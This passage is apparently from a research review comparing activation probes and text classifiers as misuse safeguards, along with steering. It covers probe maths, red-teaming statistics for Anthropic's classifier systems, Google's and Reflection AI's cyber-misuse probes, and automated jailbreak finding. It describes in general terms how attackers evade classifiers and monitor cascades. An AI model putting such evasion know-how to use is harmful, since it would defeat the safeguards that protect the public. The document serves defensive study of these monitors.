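$$A = \frac{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}\,(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{y}_j)}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}$$

Training sets both vectors. The vector $\mathbf{v}$ gives each token a score, and $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much that score counts. A probe can also add up the results of several heads, each tuned to different evidence.

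Attention works well on short prompts but weakens on long ones, because the weights have to add up to 1. If a harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it has 91% of the total weight in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.1% in a prompt of a million, where the result depends almost entirely on the ordinary tokens.

MultiMax, a design by Kramár and colleagues, removes the competition between tokens by having each head take only the highest value of $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{y}_j$ in the prompt. Surrounding text therefore doesn't dilute a harmful passage's effect on the score. But as with the highest-token method, more harmless text means more chances of a stray high value. Two probes trained with MultiMax flagged 8% and 82% of harmless long prompts.

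The team's preferred design combines the two ideas by computing an attention-weighted average inside every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeping the highest average. A harmful token is then averaged with only nine others, however long the prompt is, and a weak spike among ordinary tokens is averaged down. The team also ran AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly rewrites programs with a language model and keeps the better ones. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The researchers selected two for testing, and both relied on maximums much as MultiMax does.

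These methods can all run while text is arriving. An attention probe might seem to need every earlier token again at each step, but Kramár and colleagues show that two stored numbers per head are enough. One is the current average $A_n$ and the other tracks the total weight so far. The update is

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(v_{n+1} - A_n)$$

where $v_{n+1}$ is the new token's score and $\beta_{n+1}$ is its share of the total weight. This is a moving average again, except that the step size depends on the token instead of staying at 0.5.

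A maximum over the whole conversation also can't come down once it is high, even if the model refuses and the user moves on to something harmless. This matters more for agents that work through long tasks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam to address this problem. The probe is a small recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the conversation and updates it at every token. Training sets how quickly older information fades from the summary.

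A probe needs finer labels to learn when to lower its score. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. A model then labelled each chunk by answering a fixed set of policy questions, so a harmful request and the refusal that follows it can have different labels. Chunks whose answers could support either label were left unlabelled and used only as context. The training set has more than a million labelled chunks.

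### When one label covers the whole exchange

Anthropic's training data has a single label for each exchange, which makes it harder to train a probe that must score every token. For example, two exchanges might open with the same harmless chemistry question, after which one goes on to a class exercise and the other to instructions for a weapon. The activations in the shared opening are identical, so the probe must give both openings the same score, $p$. If every token gets the label of its exchange, training pushes $p$ up in one case and down in the other. The loss for the pair is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.5$, so the probe would learn to rate the harmless question as 50% likely to be misuse.

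The first Constitutional Classifiers handled a similar problem by training on the highest score so far. *Constitutional Classifiers++* instead makes two other changes for its probes, which it reports work better. One is smoothing, which replaces the score at a single token during training with $\bar z_t$, the mean of the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens. An isolated spike then has little effect, so the probe has to detect harm across a run of tokens. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 worked less well. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

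The other change is to weight the tokens in the loss. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ as the binary cross-entropy from the earlier classifiers, the loss for an exchange is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1 and are largest for the tokens with the highest scores. The temperature $\tau$, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on those tokens.

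For example, a harmful exchange might have smoothed scores of −3, −3, −3, 2 and 3, where the first three tokens are a harmless opening. With equal weights, the opening would account for 98% of the loss, and the probe would mostly be trained to score harmless text as harmful. With the softmax weights, the three opening tokens together get 0.5% of the weight and the last two get 27% and 73%, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

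If the probe misses the harm in an exchange and gives every token a score of −3, the weights are equal and the loss stays large, so training still corrects the miss. In a harmless exchange with scores of −3, −3, −3, −3 and 2, the mistaken 2 gets 97% of the weight. This heavy penalty suits a live system, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. Weighting by the absolute score would not work, because it would penalise the probe for correctly giving −3 to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange.

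Alfano and colleagues apply the same weighting within each chunk. Their labels already separate most openings from endings, so the weighting mainly determines which tokens in the chunk should trigger the alarm.

### Why a probe costs almost nothing

A linear probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. With $L$ layers and $d$ numbers per layer, an all-layer probe needs about $2Ld$ operations per token. A language model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a separate classifier with four billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B with a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, and reports that the probe needs 377,000 operations per token.

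That figure assumes 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, but Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per layer, according to Ji's *Gemma explained* (2025), a post on Google's developer blog. The parameter counts in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) also allow a slightly more exact figure for the small model.

| | Anthropic's illustration | With Google's figures |
|---|---|---|
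| Layers | 46 | 62 |
| Numbers per layer | 4,096 | 5,376 |
| Probe, operations per token | 377,000 | 667,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B, operations per token | 8 billion | 7.8 billion |
| Small model's cost relative to the probe's | 21,000 times | 12,000 times |

The correction nearly doubles the probe's computation, but the conclusion still holds because the probe adds only about 0.001% to the 54 billion operations that Gemma 3 27B needs per token. More elaborate probes don't need much more computation. The recurrent probe on Beam has about 350,000 trained numbers, which suggests roughly 700,000 operations per token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports an even larger gap, with probes needing about a millionth of the computation of medium-sized language models that performed comparably.

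Operation counts leave out the work of getting the activations to the probe. On Beam, Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% drop in output with 64 simultaneous users, but that figure excludes the cost of the additional graphics processor that ran the probe.

### Running probes inside serving software

Providers run models with software called a serving engine, which processes many users' requests together to keep the hardware busy. This makes it hard to tell whose activations are whose. In one step, rows 0 to 3 of a layer's output might belong to one user's new prompt, row 4 to a second user's half-written answer and row 5 to a third user's. By the next step, one of the answers might have finished, shifting the rows. A mistake in matching rows to users could give one user's score to another.

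Undercurrent, the open-source library that Khatri released in 2026, does this for vLLM, a widely used serving engine. It reads the engine's schedule at every step to work out which request and token each row belongs to. It also guards against capturing incomplete activations. In some models, vLLM's layers return two sets of numbers that software must add together to get the activations a probe expects. Using only the first set would still produce a score, but a meaningless one. Khatri therefore tests whether the activations captured from vLLM match those from a simpler engine to within 0.1%.

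The operator chooses whether each probe runs inline or asynchronously. An inline probe runs as part of generation and can stop the request. If it takes too long, the operator's settings determine whether the answer continues unchecked or stops. An asynchronous probe works through a queue without holding up the answer, but it can fall behind. Khatri tested one that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model took. When the library dropped activations that overflowed the queue, about half went unscored. When it made the model wait instead, output fell by 53%.

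Stopping a request also takes time. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model generates at least one more token after the probe flags the request. Waiting for a slow inline probe delays every request in the batch.

Khatri's timings come from GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7%. Khatri gives no timings for the graphics processors that providers use. These generate each token much faster, so the same delay would be a larger share of the total time. The vLLM part of the library is still experimental. It supports only one minor version of vLLM, and Khatri has validated it only with one worker process, whereas large models usually run across many processors.

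### Limits of the method

A probe's weights are specific to the model that produced its training activations. Another model may have layers of a different width, and even if the width is the same, the directions in its activations can mean different things. When a provider replaces the model, it normally has to collect new activations and retrain the probe. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, point out that this is inexpensive as long as the labelled texts still exist. If the developer has deleted them, or an outside vendor holds them, the old probe may be the only starting point.

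For that situation, Alpman and Altun ran 600 ordinary, unlabelled sentences through both models, computed the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5. Across 30 pairs of models, the best transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing on tasks where the label depended only on the prompt. The transferred probes did worse at predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it would change its answer to agree with the user, and on long documents with hidden instructions.

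Probes transfer more easily to a successor built from the same base model. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and found that they still worked, unchanged, on two descendants of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. *Represented but misread* (2026) found similar transfer for probes that identify who wrote a text, but only at the tokens of the text itself. Further training had reorganised the activations at the position where the model begins its answer, so a probe that reads that position is probably less likely to work after an update. Even when a probe transfers, its threshold needs checking, because a good AUROC shows only that the probe ranks examples well, and the false-positive rate at the old threshold may have changed.

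Probes also require access to the serving engine. A company that builds a product on someone else's model through an API receives only text, so it can't add a probe unless the provider exposes the activations or releases the weights.

Finally, a probe gives a score without a reason. A judge model can name the rule a request breaks, and Claude's self-assessment includes a sentence of explanation. A probe that scores every token can show a reviewer where in the text the score rose, but not whether the cause was a dangerous request or alarming vocabulary. Tsatsos found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful. A person or a second model still has to read the exchange to find out what raised the score.

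## Which is more robust and cheaper, a probe or a text classifier?

A probe costs far less to run than a text classifier. It is less clear whether a probe is also harder to evade, because few tests have used the same attackers against both. Most of the evidence comes from companies testing their own detectors, and the largest of these efforts, at Anthropic, led to a system that combines a probe with a text classifier.

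### Anthropic's four systems

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's researchers built four sets of safeguards to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and paid people to attack each one. The first was a new version of the 2025 design, with one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got past it by exploiting the fact that the classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately.

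These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. An attacker may therefore get a worse answer than an ordinary user would. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a persistent attacker could find one that reduces the model's capability less.

The second system used a single exchange classifier, which scored the prompt alone, then scored the answer in batches of tokens as the model wrote it, each time together with the conversation. For this, the researchers reused their input classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, without training it specially to read answers. The safeguards used 50% more compute than before because a smaller model had previously read the answers.

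To reduce cost, the third system used a cascade of two text classifiers that both read the full exchange. The first was about a third the size of the second and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. The second, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, made the decision.

In the fourth system, a linear probe on the guarded model's activations replaced the smaller text classifier. It scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the remaining text classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two raw scores:

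$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a slightly negative classifier score, whereas in an ordinary cascade the second stage would overrule the first.

| System | Guarded model | Relative computing | Serious weaknesses found | Production refusals |
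|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

One attack exposed a serious weakness by getting answers to more than five of eight test questions. Each answer had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

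Two versions of the paper's abstract give figures for different systems. The abstract on the conference website gives figures for the cascade of two text classifiers: a 5.4-fold cost reduction, a 0.036% refusal rate and more than 560,000 red-team queries. The abstract in the published proceedings gives figures for the final system with the probe: a 40-fold cost reduction, a 0.05% refusal rate and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming.

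### How much of the saving comes from the probe

The final system's 40-fold reduction in computing is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Part of that reduction did not come from probes. The updated text classifier and more efficient software cut computing by a factor of three before any screening. Adding the smaller text classifier as a first stage brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4, and the probe then cut the remaining computing by a factor of about eight.

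The factor of eight is easy to reconstruct. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the cost of a cascade as

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of traffic that reaches the second. Let the larger text classifier cost 1 per exchange. In the third system, the first stage costs about a third and 10% of traffic reaches the second, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that. A probe's cost is close to zero, and only 5.5% of traffic goes further, so the total falls to 0.055, about an eighth.

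The saving comes from removing a model that had to process all the traffic. Nearly all the remaining cost is in the text classifier, so making it more efficient would now help almost as much as sending it less traffic.

The final system needs 3.5% as much compute as the first. If the first system added about a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 classifiers did, the final one would add a little under 1%.

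The refusal rate fell less than the paper suggests. The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 work, but the 0.38% was only the increase in refusals that the classifiers caused. Anthropic's rebuild of the older design is a better baseline, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system also refused more often than the two systems before it.

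Even that comparison is loose, because the figures for the first three systems come from their first week in production, while the final system's figure comes from a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. In the shadow run, the safeguards scored real traffic without acting on it. People who get a refusal often reword their question or give up, so traffic under a live safeguard may differ.

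### The probe and the classifier on the same attacks

Before building the final system, the team compared the detectors on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers trying to get weapons information. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had gone into training. The team set each detector to refuse 0.1% of a public set of chat conversations. They cut the exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test left out the very long inputs that defeat some probes.

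The probe, which read activations from Claude Sonnet 4, missed about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller text classifier and almost as few as the one based on Haiku 4.5. This is a large improvement on the result of Anthropic's earlier study, in which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe performed about as well as a text classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, though *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives no figure for the difference. The difference matters because setting every detector to the same average refusal rate hides it.

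Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku-based classifier's score worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the two text classifiers' scores, even though the probe requires almost no computation and the second text classifier requires a lot. On these recorded attacks, a cascade of probe and text classifier beat the text classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation.

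To find the reason, the researchers compared how the detectors ranked the attacks from least to most suspicious. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed more closely with each other than the probe's did with the Haiku-based classifier's. The probe therefore tended to make different mistakes, even though it had learned from the same kind of data and its training labels came from another text classifier.

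A simplified model shows how much this can matter. Suppose two equally good detectors give harmless exchanges scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful exchanges scores with mean 5 and the same spread. A threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two detectors' errors, averaging their scores shrinks the spread to $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$. With the threshold lowered to keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the share of harmful exchanges missed is

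$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi\!\left(3.09 - \frac{5}{\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Detectors | Correlation of errors | Harmful exchanges missed |
|---|---|---|
| One alone | – | 2.8% |
| Two, nearly alike | 0.9 | 2.1% |
| Two, fairly different | 0.5 | 0.4% |

Adding a second, equally good detector with different weaknesses cuts misses by somewhat less than seven-eighths, while adding a near-copy of the first barely helps. A weaker detector can also be worth adding if its mistakes are different enough.

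The difference probably arises partly because a text classifier has to interpret the exchange itself, often with a smaller model than the one it guards, while a probe reads the guarded model's activations. If a disguised request is too obscure for the classifier, the guarded model must still decode it to give a useful answer, and its activations may reflect the decoded meaning. Different methods also seem to catch different misuse in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026, self-assessment, in which Claude rates its own conversations, has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

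Testing on recorded attacks may make the probe look better than it is, however. People wrote those attacks to defeat earlier safeguards, so they contain methods that worked against text classifiers and few designed to fool a probe. This could explain some of the probe's apparent independence. In their earlier study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues caution that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they read the activations of the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

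They also warn that an attacker who can keep the score low at a cascade's first stage never has to fool the second. Anthropic's final system reduces this risk by setting the first threshold low, and it escalates about 110 exchanges for every one it refuses.

### How much the red-teaming shows

Live red-teaming avoids the problem with recorded attacks because people can adapt to the system they are testing. The final system has the lowest rate of the four, at 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand queries compared with 0.019 for the first, but that lower rate is based on a single weakness.

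If weaknesses turn up independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. An exact 95% interval contains the expected counts that would not make the observed one surprising. For one weakness, the upper limit is the value of $\lambda$ at which seeing one or none would have a probability of 2.5%:

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 5.57$$

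The lower limit is the value at which seeing at least one would have that probability:

$$1-e^{-\lambda} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 0.025$$

Dividing both by 198 gives an interval per thousand queries of about 0.0001 to 0.028. The same calculation for the others gives

| System | Weaknesses per thousand queries | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
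| Exchange classifier | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't prove that any two systems are equally robust. The first and last systems had 14 serious weaknesses between them, and the last received 22% of their combined queries. If the two were equally robust, there would be about a 15% chance of the last system having at most one of those weaknesses, so the difference could be due to luck.

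The evidence for reading the prompt and answer together is a little stronger. The three newer systems all do this and had a combined 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the first system, the chance of a result that good would be about 4.5%.

The last two systems offer the closest comparison for the probe itself, because the main change between them was replacing a small text classifier with a probe. If this change made no difference to robustness, there would be about a 50% chance of finding at most one weakness in the final system. The tests therefore provide no evidence that the probe made the system stronger or weaker. The final system used one-eighth as much computing, which may be reason enough for a provider to adopt the probe.

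More testing could settle the matter fairly quickly. If the final system had received 695,000 queries, as the first did, and weaknesses had kept appearing at the same rate, red-teamers would have found three or four. The difference between that and the 13 found in the first system would be hard to attribute to chance.

Several things besides the safeguards changed between rounds. The guarded models differed, as the table of systems shows. The researchers doubt this matters much, because the 2025 work found that the classifiers largely determine how robust the whole system is. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions. It gave red-teamers the old questions with their marking schemes, which should have made the attackers more effective. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer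 questions, so red-teamers may have put less effort into partial successes or not reported them.

The intervals are also probably too narrow, because red-team queries aren't independent. One person may send thousands of variations on one idea. The roughly 198,000 attempts on the final system took an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two attempts a minute, so each query took very little effort. Anthropic counted queries only from people whose messages its classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out those who were using their free access for something else. The number of queries therefore depends partly on the safeguard under test.

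Time to a first success shows a similar pattern, with even fewer data points. In the first system, red-teamers found four attacks that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the normal detail, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. The only serious weakness in the final system took 30 hours to find and did not get answers to all eight questions.

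The results of a bounty programme also depend on who takes part. No participant found a single attack that got full answers to every question past the cascade of two text classifiers. But a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper reports no comparable success against the final system, though it doesn't specify whether the same experts tried.

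### Google's probe for cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues at Google studied a different kind of misuse, requests for help with cyberattacks. They built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect these requests and compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to do the same from the text. Computer security is a hard case because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes read only the user's input, including earlier turns, so the study can't show how well they would catch harm that first appears in an answer.

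Long inputs were the main obstacle. An attention probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts but 88% of those in very long ones. The team's preferred design, which uses the highest average score from any short stretch of text, missed 3% of attacks in the very long prompts. Text classifiers can also miss attacks in long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest Gemini model in the comparison, missed 55% of them.

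After this repair, the probe's overall error rate was 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier. That is close for a detector that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The researchers write that another of their probes outperformed every language model, but its error rate of 2.50% was also higher than Flash's. The margins of error are wide, and the overall rate gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The probe and Flash differ much more on the separate tests.

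| Test | Google's preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised missed | 42% | 21% |

The probe did better on known jailbreaks and wrongly flagged fewer ordinary security questions. It missed about twice as many gradual or disguised attacks as the text classifier, though neither detector comes close to stopping them. A determined attacker can choose the kind of attack, so the miss rates on these attacks are probably a better measure of robustness than the overall error rate.

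Combining the two worked best, as it did at Anthropic. Google's cascade uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and sends only the cases in between to the language model. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The team reports that such a cascade can outperform Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost, although most of the differences fall within the margins of error.

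Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite work suggesting that such a reduction may be impossible. Their probes make detection cheaper, but the evidence for their robustness comes mostly from unfamiliar inputs that were not adapted to evade them.

### Designs between a probe and a classifier

Some detectors reuse the guarded model's computation but add more to it than a probe does. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues copied a model's last layer and retrained only the copy to judge prompts, so the earlier layers could be used for both answering and judging. On recorded attacks, this slightly outperformed a separate text classifier, and it added only one layer's worth of computation, while the classifier added about 25%. It also leaves the model's own answers unchanged, unlike retraining the whole model to detect misuse.

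Another option is to ask the model a question about the text and then read its activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends this "prompted probing" when a provider has enough computing power for the extra step, because it needs fewer training examples and generalizes well to new kinds of data. When computing power is limited, the study found that probes work better on the output of a sparse autoencoder than on raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

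### A probe for agents, against much larger models

The probes at Anthropic and Google performed nearly as well as text classifiers. In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI reported a probe that outperformed text classifiers on some tests. It runs on the model Beam and looks for cyber misuse in long sessions with tool use. They compared it with three language models that were given a written policy and asked to score each chunk of a conversation for harm. One of them, Kimi K3, is far larger than Beam.

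The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged no more than 5% of the harmless conversations in a deliberately difficult validation set. They then kept those thresholds for several tests.

| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 as text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
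| Harmful stand-alone requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Harmless stand-alone requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's clearest advantage over the text classifier is in locating harm within a conversation. The two are nearly equal at detecting whether a conversation contains any harm. Location matters for an agent because a provider may want to stop one dangerous command without ending hours of legitimate work. The probe's extra alarms on chunks labeled harmless were mostly in harmful conversations. When the team read some of these chunks, many seemed to contain harm that the labels had missed.

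On stand-alone requests, the text monitors did better at low false-positive rates. At a stricter setting, the probe caught 68% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 58% and wrongly flagged 0.13%. For a public service where misuse is rare, fifteen times as many false alarms would usually outweigh the extra detections. The text monitors also flagged fewer ordinary coding sessions, although they scored each session as a whole, while the probe could flag a session at any token.

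The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading activations, because the probe was trained on more than a million labelled chunks of similar conversations, while the language models had only instructions and a single attempt at each chunk. Anthropic had already found in 2025 that trained text classifiers could beat a larger prompted model. A fairer comparison would use a text classifier trained on the same chunks, which the study didn't include.

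Real traffic was also harder to classify than synthetic traffic. At the stricter setting, the probe caught 92% of harmful conversations from the team's automated red-teaming, but only 73% of those from deployment.

To test the probe on successful attacks, the team replayed jailbreaks that an outside company's automated attacker had found against Beam. With the probe, the share of attempts that succeeded without raising an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Of 88 types of harmful behaviour, 77 had at least one successful attack before monitoring, and 16 still had one that the probe missed. But the attacker had no feedback from the probe, so it is unknown how quickly it would have found more attacks that the probe misses if it had.

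The probe added more to the cost of serving the model than its small size suggests. With 64 users, running the probe on a fifth graphics processor, alongside the four that ran the model, reduced Beam's output by only 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20%. When the probe shared the existing four processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing is therefore cheaper, unless one extra processor can serve several copies of the model. In both setups, the probe did far less computation than the language models, which had to reread the conversation.

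### Automated attackers and government testers

Human red-teaming may understate how many weaknesses a safeguard has. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) describes Anvil, an automated red-teaming system that Anthropic built on Claude. In one bounty programme for a biology classifier, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, and weaker ones for three others. Across 24 biology tests, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the human testers in 23 and matched them in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) gives Anvil's time as under 48 hours.

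A figure such as one weakness in 198,000 queries is hard to apply to late 2026, because it reflects what people found under the rules of a bounty programme a year earlier. An attacker with a capable model may need far fewer attempts. In a separate test about leaks of a model's private reasoning, 智东西 reports that Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, compared with about 102,200 for human experts. Developers can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses before release, but this helps only if they can retrain the detector as fast as others can break it. Probes have an advantage here because they train quickly.

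The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the research group FAR.AI have also red-teamed versions of Anthropic's system, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The paper doesn't specify which versions they attacked or report what they found, so their work can't yet help rank probes and text classifiers.

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3, focusing on its cybersecurity abilities. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that the assessment found the model's safeguards failed to keep it from helping with offensive operations. This finding concerns one model's protections as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how a separate probe or text classifier would have performed. Callahan also points out that anyone who runs the released weights on their own computers does so without the safeguards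 on Moonshot AI's servers. A probe, however cheap or robust, would have the same limitation, because whoever runs the model decides whether to attach one.

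## Can steering a model's activations restrict what it produces?

Unlike a probe, steering changes a model's activations. Researchers have used it to make open models refuse more harmful requests and to stop them from adopting harmful characters. It has also made answers to harmless questions worse, sometimes severely, and the versions designed to avoid this need a detector to trigger the steering.

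### Finding a direction

The simplest way to find a steering direction is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest, average the activations for each set at one layer, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}, \qquad \mathbf{v} = \frac{\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert}$$

Dividing $\mathbf{d}$ by its length gives a vector of length 1. Suppose a toy model has two activations per token, which average (2, 3) on prompts it refuses and (0.5, 1) on prompts it answers. The difference is $\mathbf{d} = (1.5, 2)$, its length is 2.5, and the direction is $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$.

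The direction's meaning depends on the prompts. If one set is harmful and the other harmless, the direction reflects the difference in subject matter as well as the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim et al., 2026) therefore uses harmful prompts in both sets and compares those the model refused with those it answered.

Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates activations into a long list of features and uses a direction for each feature to translate them back. Training the autoencoder requires no labelled prompts, but someone still has to work out what each feature does. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked at the features active while a model refused a single request for firebomb instructions. They found fewer than 100 candidates and tested which ones increased refusals when amplified.

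### Adding, removing and capping

The component of an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ along the direction is the dot product $\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}$. Software can add a multiple of the direction, remove the component, or cap it at a limit $\tau$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{add:}\quad & \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}\\
\text{remove:}\quad & \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}\\
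\text{cap:}\quad & \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \max(\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}-\tau,\,0)\,\mathbf{v}
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$ now stands for a behaviour the provider wants less of. A token with activations (3, 1) has a high component of $3\times0.6 + 1\times0.8 = 2.6$, while one with activations (1, 0) has a component of only 0.6.

| Edit | Result for (3, 1) | New component | Result for (1, 0) | New component |
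|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Add −2**v** | (1.8, −0.6) | 0.6 | (−0.2, −1.6) | −1.4 |
| Remove the component | (1.44, −1.08) | 0 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0 |
| Cap at 1 | (2.04, −0.28) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

Adding a fixed multiple of a steering vector shifts every token's activation equally, so it can push an ordinary token to a value the model rarely produces. Removing the activation's component along that vector also changes ordinary tokens. Capping the component changes only tokens that exceed the cap, so it leaves ordinary tokens unchanged.

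All three edits can change the model's other behaviours, even though they preserve the part of the activations perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$. The directions for those behaviours are rarely exactly perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, and later layers mix the edited part with the rest.

With a sparse autoencoder, researchers often clamp a feature, which means holding it at a fixed value $c$. If the feature currently has value $z$ and its direction is $\mathbf{d}_f$, the edit works out as

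$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (c - z)\,\mathbf{d}_f$$

Clamping a refusal feature at 10 adds 8 times the feature's direction to the model's activations when the feature is already at 2, and 10 times when it is at 0. Clamping therefore changes the activations most on prompts the model had no tendency to refuse.

### Steering every prompt towards refusal

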